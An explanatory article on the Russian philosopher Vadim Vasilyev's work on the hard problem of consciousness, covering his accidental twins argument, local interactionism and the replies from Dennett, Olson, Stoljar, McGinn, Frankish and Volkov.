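# Vadim Vasilyev on consciousness, the hard problem and artificial minds

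## Who is Vadim Vasilyev, and what problem does he try to solve?

Vadim Valerievich Vasilyev (born 1969; also spelled Vasiliev in English) is a Russian philosopher and historian of philosophy at Moscow State University. He writes on consciousness, free will and eighteenth-century thought. In the philosophy of mind he is known for *local interactionism*, the view that a person's experiences affect what the person does, even though every physical event has a physical cause. Many philosophers think these two claims cannot both be true. The view addresses the *hard problem of consciousness*, the question of why and how subjective experience accompanies brain activity.

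### From Kant to consciousness

Vasilyev came to the subject through the history of philosophy. Thomas Beavitt outlines his career in *Vasiliev's 'Consciousness and Things'* (2023), a long English review of one of Vasilyev's books. Vasilyev comes from Barnaul in Siberia and graduated from the philosophy faculty of Moscow State University in 1993. Russia has two research degrees, and he wrote a thesis for each. The first, in 1995, was on Kant's deduction of the categories, Kant's attempt to prove that certain basic concepts, such as causality, must apply to everything people can experience. The second, in 2002, was on doctrines of the soul in eighteenth-century Western Europe.

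Vasilyev published books on Kant's metaphysics (1998) and the psychology of the Enlightenment (2003) before his first book on the hard problem (2009). He then published *Consciousness and Things* (2014), an essay on free will (2017) and a study of David Hume (2020). He has continued his historical work throughout, and in *Кантоведческие исследования на кафедре ИЗФ*, Vasilyev and Loginov (2024) surveyed the research on Kant in Vasilyev's department. His new book, *The Foundations of Philosophy*, became available for pre-order in March 2026, according to the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies' *All events*.

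He heads the university's department of the history of foreign philosophy and is a corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the rank below full membership. He also co-directs the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies with the American philosopher Robert Howell. The Center's *People* page still listed him in all three roles in 2026. In *О персональной философии* ("On Personal Philosophy", 2021), a published conversation with the philosopher Yuri Reznik, he said he had never sought any of his administrative posts, but people asked him and he found it awkward to refuse.

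### The hard problem

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, made the hard problem famous in a talk at the University of Arizona in 1994. He separated it from the easy problems of consciousness, which concern psychological mechanisms, such as how the brain tells a ripe tomato from a green one or how a person reports being tired. These may take decades of laboratory work to solve, but everyone knows that an answer would describe the mechanism responsible. The hard problem would remain even then, because a scientist could know every step between light entering the eye and the mouth forming the word "red" and still ask why any of it comes with an experience of red.

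Chalmers told Vasilyev that he had begun using the distinction in a seminar at Washington University in late 1993, according to *"The Hard Problem of Consciousness" and Two Arguments for Interactionism* (Vasilyev 2009). The usual question is why and how brain activity gives rise to consciousness. Vasilyev asks only why subjective experience accompanies brain activity, which he regards as a more neutral way to put the deepest part of the question. The phrase "gives rise to" implies that the brain produces experience, and some of the theories in dispute deny that the two are separate things.

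### The terms of the debate

The experiences that make the problem hard have felt qualities, or *qualia*, such as the pain of a stubbed toe or the smell of coffee. Vasilyev holds that conscious desires have them too, since a conscious desire feels like something to the person who has it, though he grants that a philosopher can treat thirst as just a disposition to drink.

When a thirsty person reaches for a glass of water, neurons fire, the person feels thirsty, and the arm moves. On the *identity theory*, mental states are physical states of the brain, so the feeling and the firing are the same thing. On *epiphenomenalism*, they are two things, and only the neurons move the arm. The brain also produces the feeling, but the feeling affects nothing physical, just as the hand's shadow moves towards the glass without helping to lift it. On *interactionism*, they are also two things, but the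 feeling helps to move the arm, and without it the person would not have reached for the glass. Interactionists need not believe in an immaterial soul. Vasilyev leans towards an "emergent" version, in which the mental states that influence the brain also arise from it.

*Functionalism* defines a mental state by what it does, much as we define a mousetrap. A mousetrap may be a spring on a board or a plastic box with a door, as long as it catches mice. For a functionalist, thirst is whatever state results from a lack of water and makes the body look for a drink, so different materials could realise it.

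According to *illusionism*, experience only seems to have the special felt qualities that create the hard problem. A straight stick half under water looks bent, and a theory only has to explain why it looks that way. Illusionists likewise think the task is to explain why people are so sure that their experiences of pain and colour have an inner quality that no account of the brain could capture. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was the best-known defender of this approach.

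The obvious difficulty for interactionism is *causal closure*, the principle that every physical event has a physical cause. A glass falls off a table because an elbow knocked it. Muscles moved the elbow, nerve impulses contracted the muscles, and however far back one follows the chain, every cause is physical. If the impulses were enough to move the arm, the felt thirst seems to play no part in moving it. Vasilyev thinks so few analytic philosophers are interactionists because they fear breaking this principle.

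The last piece of vocabulary is *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. The image on a screen supervenes on the pixels, since nobody can change the image and leave every pixel as it was. *Local supervenience* applies this idea to brains: physically identical brains must have the same mental states. Beavitt reports Vasilyev's way of posing the issue, which is whether an exact physical copy of a brain would, as a matter of natural necessity, bring with it an exact copy of the mental states that go with that brain. *Global supervenience* compares whole worlds: physically identical worlds must contain the same mental states. If P(x) is the complete physical state of x and M(x) is everything mental that belongs to x, both theses have the same form:

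P(x) = P(y) ⇒ M(x) = M(y)

In the local thesis x and y are brains, and in the global thesis they are worlds.

A property can supervene globally without supervening locally. A banknote and a perfect forgery are physically alike, but only one is genuine, because only one came off the central bank's press. Being genuine therefore does not supervene on the paper. Yet two worlds that match in every physical detail, including the history of their printing presses, must also match in which notes are genuine. Vasilyev relies on this distinction between local and global supervenience to deny that the mind supervenes locally on the brain while keeping causal closure.

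### The book of 2009

*Трудная проблема сознания* ("The Hard Problem of Consciousness") appeared in Moscow in 2009. According to the summary by the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, Vasilyev starts with the origins of the hard problem and relates it to two older ones: the mind–body problem, which is how mental and physical things relate in general, and the problem of mental causation, which is how a thought or feeling could make a body move. He then examines the work of John Searle, Dennett, Chalmers and many other analytic philosophers. In the last part he gives his own solution, which he intends to avoid the conceptual dead ends of the others and to fit common-sense intuitions.

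The three main figures disagree about what there is to explain. Searle, an American philosopher, held that experience is a real biological product of the brain and that running a computer program could never be enough for understanding. He argued for the second claim with his Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980. Dennett thought that nothing is left over once science has explained what the brain does. In a 2010 interview with Vasilyev and his colleague Dmitry Volkov, he called it "very tempting" but "just wrong" to think that brain signals at some point pass into another medium and acquire a glow of consciousness. He held that a content is conscious when it gains enough influence over the rest of the brain, which he called "fame in the brain". Chalmers thinks experience is real and irreducible. He is not an epiphenomenalist, but he believes that epiphenomenalism has no crucial logical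 flaw.

Common sense is hard to respect because two of its convictions seem to conflict. In their conversation, Vasilyev and Reznik discuss the everyday convictions that Vasilyev has since tried to clarify. People believe that physical things have physical explanations, but also that desires and feelings can influence behaviour. Vasilyev wants to keep both convictions, whereas an epiphenomenalist gives up the second and a traditional interactionist puts the first at risk.

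He also had to explain why a philosopher should attempt this at all. In his English article of the same year, Vasilyev describes what he saw as a consensus after fifteen years of debate that the hard problem looks philosophical, but that if anyone solves it, neuroscientists will. Chalmers thought it better to avoid such sociological remarks, but Vasilyev kept it. He called the consensus strange because he thought a promising philosophical answer was available. On this answer, without subjective experience the brain could not work as it usually does or produce the behaviour that normal human beings show in ordinary life. If that is right, it at least begins to answer the "why" question.

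It would be hard to settle by experiment whether Vasilyev is right that consciousness affects behaviour. An identity theorist, an epiphenomenalist and an interactionist all expect felt thirst to go together with certain brain activity, so a recording that shows the two together favours none of them. Vasilyev notes that an epiphenomenalist could even cite the experiments of Benjamin Libet in support. Libet, an American neuroscientist, found that brain activity leading up to a simple movement began before his subjects were aware of deciding to move. A philosopher can instead ask which theory of experience is consistent with the other things people believe, for instance about causes, memory and the minds of others. This is conceptual analysis, the method Vasilyev uses to argue for his view.

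The method has a limit, which Vasilyev states himself. He told Reznik that he asks how people must think of the relation between the mental and the physical, given their cognitive faculties, rather than how the two are related in themselves. He calls this project *phenomenalist ontology* (some English texts say "phenomenological") and expects exact results from it, because the inquiry never goes beyond what is given to the inquirer. But the exactness depends on asking this narrower question, so someone could accept every step of such an argument and still wonder whether the world is as people must picture it.

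Dennett objected more bluntly in the 2010 interview, which the Center later posted as *Интервью с Дэниелом К. Дэннетом* (2018). When Vasilyev remarked that Hume, Dennett's favourite philosopher, had been an armchair philosopher who did not care much for experiments, Dennett answered that those were the early days. He said that nobody can be a good philosopher now by knowing only philosophy, and that almost nothing in the tradition of pure armchair metaphysics is worth doing. Eleven years later Vasilyev still held the opposite view. He told Reznik that philosophers must rethink the armchair method if their subject is not to dissolve into experimental science. He said he was glad to be on the periphery of analytic philosophy because everything in the centre had long since gone stiff.

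### The Moscow Center

Vasilyev had much of his contact with these philosophers through the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, a research unit at the university's philosophy faculty. Volkov, an internet entrepreneur who wrote his thesis on Dennett's theory of consciousness, founded the Center, according to a Guardian article that it quotes in *Why can't the world's greatest minds solve the mystery of consciousness?* (2018). The Center lists its subjects as the mind–body problem, free will, moral responsibility, personal identity and artificial intelligence. Its website carries papers by Vasilyev and his colleagues, and its YouTube channel has recordings of research seminars and of lectures at the university by Searle, Dennett, Chalmers, Patricia Churchland and others, according to its *Public lectures* page.

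Vasilyev was teaching a wider circle about consciousness by the time his book came out. From 27 to 29 November 2009 he took part in the philosophy faculty's consciousness studies retreat at Krasnovidovo, west of Moscow, which *The Moscow State University Consciousness Studies Retreat* (2018) describes as an annual event. Forty students and teachers came. In the tribute *Professor Vasilyev is 50!* (2022), his colleagues at the Center credit him with forming a school of young philosophers. One of them, Anton Kuznetsov, has written about local interactionism as a new solution to the problem of mental causation.

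The first interview with Dennett took place on 5 March 2010. Dennett came to Moscow in 2012 and lectured at the university on 21 June about Hume's "strange inversion" in consciousness (the Center's *Lecture by Daniel Dennett in MSU*, 2018). Vasilyev and Volkov interviewed him again that day (*Consciousness Explained. Interview with Daniel Dennett*, 2018).

The Center's best-known event was a conference held from 12 to 19 June 2014 on a schooner sailing along the coast of Greenland. Dennett, Chalmers, Paul and Patricia Churchland, Andy Clark and several other philosophers took part, along with teachers and students from Moscow. Volkov paid for it. Vasilyev is not among the participants named in the Center's *Conferences and the round table discussions*. Each speaker had to present a colleague's ideas instead of their own, along with the main criticisms of those ideas, and the colleague then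 replied. The participants disagreed about illusionism. One of them argued soon afterwards, in *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* (2014), that the case for illusionism rests on a confusion about science, because neuroscientists find out what the brain does, while experience belongs to what the brain is in itself.

Chalmers visited Moscow from 11 to 14 June 2016. His photo page, *A visit to the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies*, shows him with Vasilyev, Volkov and David Dubrovsky, whom Chalmers calls a Russian pioneer of functionalism. On the last day he lectured on the hard problem at the university. More than 600 people came, and the organisers had to move to a larger hall, according to the Center's *The lecture of David Chalmers was held at MSU June 14th* (2018). Chalmers mentioned Vasilyev, Dubrovsky and the physiologist Ivan Pavlov among the Russians who had worked on the problem.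 He favoured two solutions, panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter, and a form of interactionism that gives consciousness a role in quantum physics. Vasilyev's interactionism relies on neither panpsychism nor quantum physics.

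## Why does he think that consciousness affects behaviour?

Vasilyev reaches interactionism by ruling out its rivals. In his English article of 2009, he considers three ways the brain might need experience to work normally. Experience could underlie physical properties, be identical with brain activity, or be something distinct that influences brain activity. Chalmers explored the first idea in 1996, and Vasilyev sets it aside at the start as highly speculative. He then argues against the second, the identity theory. That leaves epiphenomenalism as the only serious alternative to interactionism.

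### Two clocks and one planet

Vasilyev accepts the best-known objections to the identity theory, by Saul Kripke, Chalmers and Michael McKinsey, which are based on the meanings of mental and physical terms. He adds that nobody could verify the theory. Astronomers could establish that the Morning Star and the Evening Star were both Venus by tracking the object across the sky. But an experiment can establish only that pain and firing neurons occur together, and most identity theorists themselves say that identity is more than correlation.

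They usually answer that identity is the best explanation of the correlation. Vasilyev replies with the example of two clocks of different construction, in different parts of the world, that keep exactly the same time for no known reason. We could "explain" this by saying that they are really one clock, but we cannot even imagine how that could be true, let alone check it. He concludes that an inference to the best explanation makes sense only when someone could verify the result. Many philosophers reject verification as a general test of statements. Vasilyev thinks their criticism works for abstract statements, but that the identity theory is a factual one.

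The clock example is unfair to the identity theory in one respect. We know there are two clocks because they stand in two places, but nobody has found a pain in one place and its neurons in another. The demand for verification also applies to the opposite view. If no experiment can tell identity from correlation, none can show that experience and brain activity are distinct. Vasilyev therefore needs another reason to think they are distinct, and he later said that his main argument provides one.

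### Does anyone else have a mind?

Before attacking epiphenomenalism, Vasilyev rejects the usual objections to it. Everyday experience seems to show that thirst makes people drink, but it shows only that the two go together, and hidden neural processes might cause both. Some philosophers argue that evolution would not have produced a useless consciousness, but a mutation that brings a useful trait can also bring a neutral one. Others argue that if experience affected nothing, nobody could know about it. This assumes that people can know only what acts on them, and an epiphenomenalist can reply that people know their own experience directly.

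His own first argument concerns other people. I believe that others have experiences because they behave as I do, and my behaviour comes with experience. But if experience has no effect on behaviour, they could behave the same way without it. An epiphenomenalist may answer that the brain processes behind my behaviour also produce my experience, so similar behaviour in others is still a sign of experience. Vasilyev asks how I could know that the same processes produce both. Common sense can't rely on laboratory data, so the epiphenomenalist has to say that a world in which behaviour and experience go together everywhere is simpler and more uniform.

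Vasilyev thinks that simplicity counts against epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. If that view were true, other people's minds would explain nothing, so it would be simpler to suppose that mine is the only one. I could still predict what people will do by treating them *as if* they had beliefs and desires, as I do with a chess computer. Epiphenomenalism would thus lead me to regard everyone else as a *zombie*, a being that is physically and behaviourally just like a person but has no experience. Common sense rules that out, so Vasilyev concludes that it also rules out epiphenomenalism.

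An epiphenomenalist can measure simplicity by the laws a world needs instead of the number of minds in it. The world with a single conscious person contains fewer minds, but it needs a strange law of nature under which one human brain produces experience and billions of similar brains do not. Most people would probably prefer a simpler law to fewer minds. Vasilyev calls his first argument only "relatively new" and relies more on his second, which he hopes is conclusive.

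### One brain, two histories

The second argument became the centre of his 2014 book *Consciousness and Things*, as the editors note in *Zombies* (Anokhin, Besedin and colleagues, 2024). Some philosophers call it the argument from causal trajectories, but Vasilyev prefers "the accidental twins argument". He restated it in *Discussion. Local Natural Supervenience and Causation* (Vasilyev, Olson and colleagues, 2021), where five philosophers replied to him. It has three premises.

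1. Identical events can have different causes. A billiard ball may start to roll because another ball hit it or because the table fell over. The state of a brain at a given moment is a complicated event, so it too could have come about in different ways. By "could" Vasilyev means that the laws of nature allow it.

2. People's memories generally reflect their real past. He has in mind episodic memory, which brings back images of particular events that only the person remembering can access directly. Memory makes mistakes, but different pasts tend to leave different memories.

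3. Behaviour tends to match mental states. Someone who wants juice will usually choose juice over Coke.

Suppose Vera grew up in Moscow, where her grandmother gave her apple juice every summer. Nina grew up in London, where her father bought her a Coke after each swimming lesson. At noon today, by coincidence, their bodies and brains are physically identical, atom for atom. Each is standing in front of a glass of apple juice and a glass of Coke.

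The first premise allows this to happen. The second implies that Vera probably remembers her grandmother's garden and Nina the swimming pool. Much of what people want comes from their memories, so Vera may want the juice and Nina the Coke. The third premise implies that they will then probably reach for different glasses. Since their brains are the same, the brains alone can't explain this difference. Vasilyev concludes that it depends on what the women remember and want.

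The first two premises already lead to the denial of local supervenience. If H(x) is the history of x, and P(x) and M(x) are its physical and mental states as before, the reasoning runs:

- It is possible that P(x) = P(y) and H(x) ≠ H(y).
- When H(x) ≠ H(y), it tends to be the case that M(x) ≠ M(y).
- Therefore it is possible that P(x) = P(y) and M(x) ≠ M(y).

An epiphenomenalist could accept this conclusion and still insist that Vera and Nina will reach for the same glass. In the 2021 version, Vasilyev asks us to imagine trillions of such twins, with all kinds of memories and desires, who all behave the same way. Among them, desires would not match actions. Our own histories are no more natural than theirs, so if the epiphenomenalist were right, it would be something like a miracle that our desires match our actions.

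The first premise also faces a difficulty, because a completely specific event might have only one possible cause. Many things can make a ball bounce, but fewer can make it bounce exactly two metres, and the range of causes might keep shrinking as the description grows more exact. Vasilyev partly agrees, but he says that a completely specific description would have to include the state of the whole world at that moment. His argument concerns local events, such as what happens in one brain, and he rewords the premise to say so.

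### The first objections

When Vasilyev first discussed the argument with colleagues, some raised *externalism*, the view associated with Hilary Putnam that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If someone had secretly replaced all the water in Vera's childhood with another liquid that looked and tasted the same, her memories would be about a different substance but would feel the same. So two people can have different histories without any difference in experience. Vasilyev agrees, but replies that other differences in history are reflected in experience, and his argument needs only those.

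The British philosopher Richard Swinburne had a different worry, that if Vera's present memories depend on her childhood as well as on her present brain, the past seems to act on the present across a gap in time. Vasilyev answers that one thing can depend on another logically rather than causally. He adds that Vera's mental states may still depend strictly on present physical facts, as long as these include facts outside her brain.

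The most damaging objection was that the imagined twins are an exception to the second premise. Memories usually match the past because past events usually leave traces in the brain. If Vera and Nina have identical brains, they have identical traces, so at least one of them must misremember her life. Vasilyev replied that his critics would have to prove this, and he saw no clear way to do so. He also asked why philosophers are so sure that the same brain must have the same experiences, when they have accepted the functionalist view that the same experience can occur in different brains.

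His critics probably do not carry the whole burden of proof. They accept that memory is generally reliable, but the evidence for this comes from people who differ in both their brains and their histories. It is not direct evidence about two people with identical brains but different histories.

### Volkov's hard disk

Dmitry Volkov, who founded the Moscow Center, defended local supervenience in 2015 by applying Vasilyev's argument to a computer. A hard disk could have reached its present state in different ways. It keeps a record of when each file was created and changed, and this record generally reflects the disk's real history. By Vasilyev's reasoning, two physically identical disks could therefore hold different records. Nobody believes that, so Volkov concluded that Vasilyev's argument must be faulty.

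Volkov doubted the obvious reply that the felt qualities of human memories make the necessary difference between them and computer records, because much of what people remember does not feel like anything. He asked what it is like to remember three foreign languages, and whether it feels different to remember four. Recalling a summer day at the dacha may bring back the smell of cut grass, but that feeling belongs to the present act of recalling and was not stored unfelt in the mind beforehand.

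Vera does not think about her grandmother's garden all the time. If the memory is preserved only in her brain when she isn't thinking about it, and Nina's brain is in the same state, it is hard to see why Vera would later remember the garden and Nina the swimming pool.

Volkov also answered an argument in Vasilyev's 2009 Russian book that local supervenience has absurd results. Suppose that many people with different pasts gradually approach the same physical state. If their minds must become identical too, each person must forget whatever the others do not share. The more such twins a person has, the less they can remember. Someone with enough twins would be almost a zombie, even though the twins live in other worlds and have no contact.

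Volkov imagined two such twins, a businessman called Dan, born in Boston, and a musician called Phil, born in Beirut. When their brains reach the same state, someone asks each of them what he does, and both say they play the piano. Dan has forgotten his years at the office but has acquired memories of jazz standards and of Art Tatum's playing. His memory has different contents, but there is no reason why it should have fewer. This removes the absurdity, although it leaves Dan with a largely false memory of his life.

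### The discussion of 2021

Evgeny Loginov, who compiled the 2021 discussion, knew of no other argument of this analytic kind about consciousness and causality in contemporary Russian philosophy. Four of the five critics focused on the step from the premises to the conclusion.

Eric Olson accepted both premises of the argument against local supervenience but denied that the conclusion follows. It may rain in Moscow tomorrow, and it may not, but it cannot do both. Similarly, two people with different pasts may be able to have identical brains, and different pasts may make different memories likely, but it doesn't follow that identical brains and different memories can occur together. Olson showed the problem by replacing "mental" with "physical" in the argument. Different pasts also tend to make people physically different, but nobody would infer that two people could be both physically identical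 and physically different. The argument would be valid if different pasts *had* to produce different memories, but Olson saw no reason to believe that, and Vasilyev agrees that they don't have to.

Vasilyev answered that two possible things can occur together unless one excludes the other, and that he had shown there was no reason to expect a conflict here. This would be enough if he were arguing only that the case is logically possible. But he claims that the laws of nature allow it, and a law can exclude a combination that involves no contradiction, as local supervenience is supposed to do.

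Daniel Stoljar made a similar point by asking whether the people in the second premise are physical duplicates. If they are, the premise assumes that local supervenience is false, and if they are not, it has no bearing on duplicates. He compared the argument to one about colours. Two objects of exactly the same red can have different shapes, and objects with different shapes can have different colours, but it does not follow that two objects of exactly the same red can have different colours. Vasilyev replied that his premise leaves open whether the people are duplicates, and that only the conclusion is about duplicates. But the matching premise in the colour argument also leaves open whether the objects are the same red, and that argument still fails.

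Colin McGinn thought the argument depended entirely on how closely memories reflect the past. Someone may seem to remember playing tennis yesterday because he did, because he played two days ago, because he dreamt it or because someone gave him a drug. The memory can be the same each time, presumably because the brain is in a similar state. McGinn could not believe that two identical brains might hold memories of a life in Moscow and a life in London. Vasilyev agreed that memories can be false, but said he needs only the possibility that they are true. If McGinn says that the same memory always requires the same brain state, he assumes what he has to prove. But McGinn claims that the same brain state guarantees the same memory, and his examples are at least consistent with that.

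Keith Frankish noted that two brains are unlikely ever to match exactly. Vasilyev replied that he needs only for it to be possible that, if they did match, they had reached the same state by different routes. Frankish then described a small camera beside the eye that stores pictures on a drive in the skull and projects them onto the retina when the user names a date. Two such devices could reach the same state by different routes, and each generally reflects its user's past, but identical drives must contain identical pictures. He added that brain damage destroys memories and that neuroscientists are finding out how the brain stores them.

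Vasilyev compared this to Volkov's objection and gave the same answer to both. An electronic memory is part of the physical system, so identical systems must have identical memories. The argument does not work for purely physical systems, but it should work for people if their experiences are not physical, or at least if we do not know that they are physical.

He had already denied that this assumes what he wants to prove. Suppose every morning a plump man enters the building across the road and a slim man comes out, and every evening the reverse happens. We may reasonably infer that they are two men working in shifts, even though we have not ruled out a single man in disguise. Vasilyev thinks we can likewise infer that mental and physical states are distinct without assuming it. However, in this story we see the difference that the two-man theory explains, whereas nobody has seen two identical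 brains with different memories. If we do not know whether memories are physical, we do not know whether the case of Vera and Nina is possible either.

### Dennett and the reality of qualia

Dennett, the fifth critic, rejected Vasilyev's starting point, which defined the felt side of a mental state as the side that seems accessible only from the first-person perspective. He replied with his 1978 story "Where Am I?", in which surgeons put his brain in a vat and build a computer that duplicates its control of his body. An unlabelled switch passes control between the brain and the computer, and he cannot tell which one is controlling his body. He took this to show that people know less about the causes of their own mental activity than they suppose, and that functionalism is a better approach than dualism.

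Vasilyev said that he did not see the parallel with his twins, but he liked the thought experiment and extended it. If one of a person's eyes and one ear received signals from one remote body, and the other eye and ear from another, the person might feel present in two places and even run into himself in the street. Vasilyev granted that such cases could cast doubt on the privacy of experience and so support the identity theory, though not enough to outweigh the reasons against it.

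Vasilyev and Dennett had already disagreed about private images in the 2010 interview. Vasilyev suggested that if he could imagine Dennett without mental images, he could imagine Dennett as a zombie. Dennett replied that a true philosophical zombie would love to remember yesterday's chocolate cake and would appear to have a rich dream life, so he could not see what the zombie lacked. He compared the idea to a cat that is atom for atom like any other, purrs and laps milk, but is somehow not alive.

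When Vasilyev pointed out that Dennett could not see his mental images, Dennett asked him to imagine a capital D lying on its side with a J attached underneath. Vasilyev saw an umbrella, and Dennett said he had just proved that he had mental images. Vasilyev accepted the proof but asked what the images were. Dennett said they were not pictures in the brain, and that we should think instead of data structures and what the brain can do with them. The test shows that Vasilyev can combine shapes in his head, and Dennett thinks nothing further needs explaining. Vasilyev wants to know about the image as it appears to the person who has it. Vasilyev's argument cannot begin if memories are only data structures, because Vera and Nina must then have the same memories.

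Frankish explains why the argument is nevertheless tempting. He thinks the brain monitors itself through a simplified display, like the icons on a computer screen, which helps it control itself without showing how it works. People's memories therefore don't seem to them like brain states, so they can easily imagine their memories changing while their brains stay the same. Frankish thinks this shows only how people conceive of memory.

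Vasilyev accepts qualia as data because he thinks that denying them would mean giving up too much. In the 2021 discussion, he rejects outright the suggestion that memory has no felt quality, calling it too counterintuitive. He and Anton Kuznetsov defend the reality of consciousness more fully in a podcast from the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies. They argue that no knowledge is possible without certainty about consciousness, and that the theory that consciousness is an illusion is inconsistent. They accept that people make mistakes about their inner lives, but in cases such as the mirror-box illusion, where a reflection makes one hand look like two, they think people misinterpret the experience and are not mistaken about the experience itself.

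Even so, Vasilyev sees value in Dennett's work. In *Daniel Dennett*, written after Dennett's death, Vasilyev (2024) argues that Dennett moved from daring, almost paradoxical claims towards views that most cognitive scientists share. He also thinks that Dennett was good for the academic philosophy he disliked, and that philosophers should not lose his legacy.

An opponent can accept that experience is real and still reject the accidental twins argument. Vera may be certain that she seems to remember her grandmother's garden, but she cannot tell from this whether the memory is a state of her brain. An identity theorist can agree that she has the experience and say that Nina, with the same brain, would have it too.

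## How can consciousness matter if every physical event has a physical cause?

Vera and Nina have identical brains but reach for different glasses, so on Vasilyev's account their memories and desires make a difference to what they do. He also accepts causal closure, so each movement must have a physical cause. In *Consciousness and Things*, Vasilyev (2014) tries to show how both can be true. He splits the mind–body problem into seven linked questions because he thinks other philosophers wrongly expect to solve it all at once, for instance by establishing that the brain produces consciousness.

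### What people cannot help believing

Vasilyev starts from a problem that Hume raised. Everyone believes that events have causes, but nobody can prove it by pure reasoning or from experience. Vasilyev sets aside whether such beliefs are true and studies what they contain and how they depend on one another. Someone who puts a kettle on the stove, leaves the kitchen and comes back to boiling water relies on three such beliefs. She assumes that the kettle kept existing while nobody was looking, that something made the water boil, and that heat will do today what it did yesterday.

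Kant based his proof on the idea that the mind uses causality to turn sensations into objects, but Vasilyev thinks the proof failed. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had the more modest aim of describing how things appear to consciousness. Vasilyev's aim is equally modest, but he thinks description alone cannot clear up what is ambiguous in people's beliefs. He therefore draws inferences, which he calls "phenomenological deductions", from the descriptions. His resulting *phenomenalist* ontology covers the world only as people must picture it.

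Beavitt doubts that these deductions differ much from Husserl's method of finding the essences of things. Alexey Safronov, a philosopher and businessman connected with the Moscow Center, complained in 2021 that Vasilyev tries to overcome the one-sidedness of the analytic and phenomenological approaches but ends up on the analytic side. Safronov is partly faulting him for missing a goal he did not set himself, since Vasilyev calls a full union of analytic and continental philosophy utopian.

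Vasilyev presents his whole project as clarifying common sense, in the tradition of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. He and Kuznetsov returned to the theme in the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies' *Is there any common sense?* (2024), which compares common sense to a fairly reliable path that people leave because the best views and the greatest treasures are elsewhere.

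### From trust in the past to causes outside the brain

Vasilyev derives causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a physical cause, from people's trust in the past as a guide to the future, not from physics. In his 2009 article, he cites the British philosopher David Papineau, who showed that experimental physicists did not presuppose the principle until the twentieth century. He adds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics give a conscious observer a role in physical events.

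Suppose a doorbell rings whenever someone presses the button. If the ringing might have no physical cause, pressing the button tomorrow would give no reason to expect a ring. A hidden mental cause would not provide a reason either, because nobody can observe other minds or, if the accidental twins argument is right, work out what they contain from nearby physical facts. Yet people do expect the bell to ring. Vasilyev concludes that their trust in past experience already includes a belief in closure. The same reasoning applies to other people's behaviour, and he thinks each of us can reasonably extend it to our own.

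He calls this argument only an outline, and its conclusion may be too strong. A physicist can believe that nothing makes a particular uranium atom decay at a particular moment and still predict how many atoms in a lump will decay this year. Trust in the past seems to require stable patterns, but perhaps not a sufficient physical cause for every event.

If we grant closure, the rest follows quickly. The twins argument says that the brain alone does not settle what a person does, and closure says that something physical does settle it. So physical factors outside the brain must contribute. Vasilyev calls them *non-local*, which here means only that they lie outside the brain and has nothing to do with quantum entanglement. Let B be the physical state of Vera's brain, W the physical state of the rest of the world, M her mental states and A her action:

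- B alone does not fix A.
- B and M together fix A.
- B and W together fix both M and A.

The second line is *local interactionism*. Anyone who considers only Vera's brain must mention her memories and desires to explain why she takes the juice. The third line, causal closure combined with global supervenience, describes the world as a whole.

Vasilyev takes the outside factors to be present physical facts that distinguish a world with Vera's past from a world with a different one. Her childhood itself is over, and it is hard to see how something that no longer exists could act now. One such present fact might be that an apple tree still stands in her grandmother's garden. Vasilyev does not say which facts matter, and in the 2021 discussion he admitted that it is not immediately clear what kind of properties they are.

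This is the hardest part of the theory to accept. Vera's body matches Nina's atom for atom, so the tree would have to affect what Vera's hand does next without first changing anything in her body. Vasilyev concedes that there is in general no empirical evidence for such non-local causation, but he accepts it because closure and the twins argument leave him no alternative. Someone who finds the tree's influence harder to believe than a twin with false memories can instead reject the twins argument.

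Global supervenience means that physically identical worlds must contain the same minds. Vasilyev derives this, too, from trust in the past. If the whole physical world returned to exactly the state it was in at noon yesterday, people would expect the same events to follow. But if the same physical world could contain different minds, it could develop differently, since minds go together with behaviour. Vera and Nina can still live in one world, as long as every exact physical copy of it also has a woman with Vera's memories in Vera's place and a woman with Nina's memories in Nina's.

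### Relevant without being efficacious

Vera's desire now seems to play no part in moving her arm, because the physical world as a whole is enough to move it. Vasilyev replies that her desire has *causal relevance*, though it lacks *causal efficacy*. A state is efficacious if it helps to produce the effect, and relevant if the real cause could not work without it, even if it produces nothing itself.

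The non-local physical factors are like a spark that sets hay alight only where there is oxygen, and Vera's mental states are like the oxygen. The comparison is imperfect because a spark can occur without oxygen, whereas the physical world as a whole always brings Vera's mental states with it. The physical factors are therefore sufficient for her action, even though they could not cause it without the mental states.

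Vasilyev gives mental states this role because non-local causation is unusual. Most events, like the ringing of a doorbell, seem to have nearby causes, so non-local factors must need some special condition to act. He finds it plausible that this condition is the presence of private mental states in the system. These states are not links in the causal chain. If the tree caused a desire and the desire then moved a neuron, the neuron would have a non-physical cause and closure would fail.

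This gives Vasilyev a fuller answer to the hard problem, which is that the brain needs experience to work normally because the non-local factors could not act without it. Experience lets an organism take its individual history into account, which could be a great evolutionary advantage. To explain how brains can produce experience, he suggests that they do so when their local physical processes leave more than one outcome open. His answer covers only why there is any experience at all, and he does not claim to explain why a particular brain state comes with the taste of apples rather than pears.

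The evolutionary part depends heavily on the twins argument. A dog that remembers where it buried a bone also takes its history into account, and a trace in its brain seems enough for that. Experience adds an advantage only if such traces are not sufficient by themselves.

E. A. Semenova, a graduate student, raised a different problem in *Осознаваемые и неосознаваемые квалиа* ("Conscious and Unconscious Qualia", 2015). Vasilyev holds that some qualia are unconscious and that these, too, are causally relevant. He also suggests that the unity of the self may be that of a system that monitors processes in the brain. Semenova thinks this explains blindsight well. People with blindsight respond to things they say they cannot see, perhaps because the monitoring system misses their visual qualia. But she asks why conscious qualia are needed if unconscious ones can already help determine behaviour.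 She suggests that conscious qualia may do the same job better or have some further function. Without an answer, Vasilyev has at most explained why brains have qualia, and still has to explain why people are aware of them.

### Does the mind still do anything?

An epiphenomenalist could accept most of this theory, because if the physical world fixes both Vera's desire and her movement, the desire may still be a by-product of the whole world rather than of the brain. Vasilyev denies that his view is epiphenomenalism on a global scale. He argues that experience leads people to expect local causes, so they can believe in a non-local physical cause only where something local, physical or not, accompanies it. Without mental states, they would have no grounds for accepting non-local causes of behaviour.

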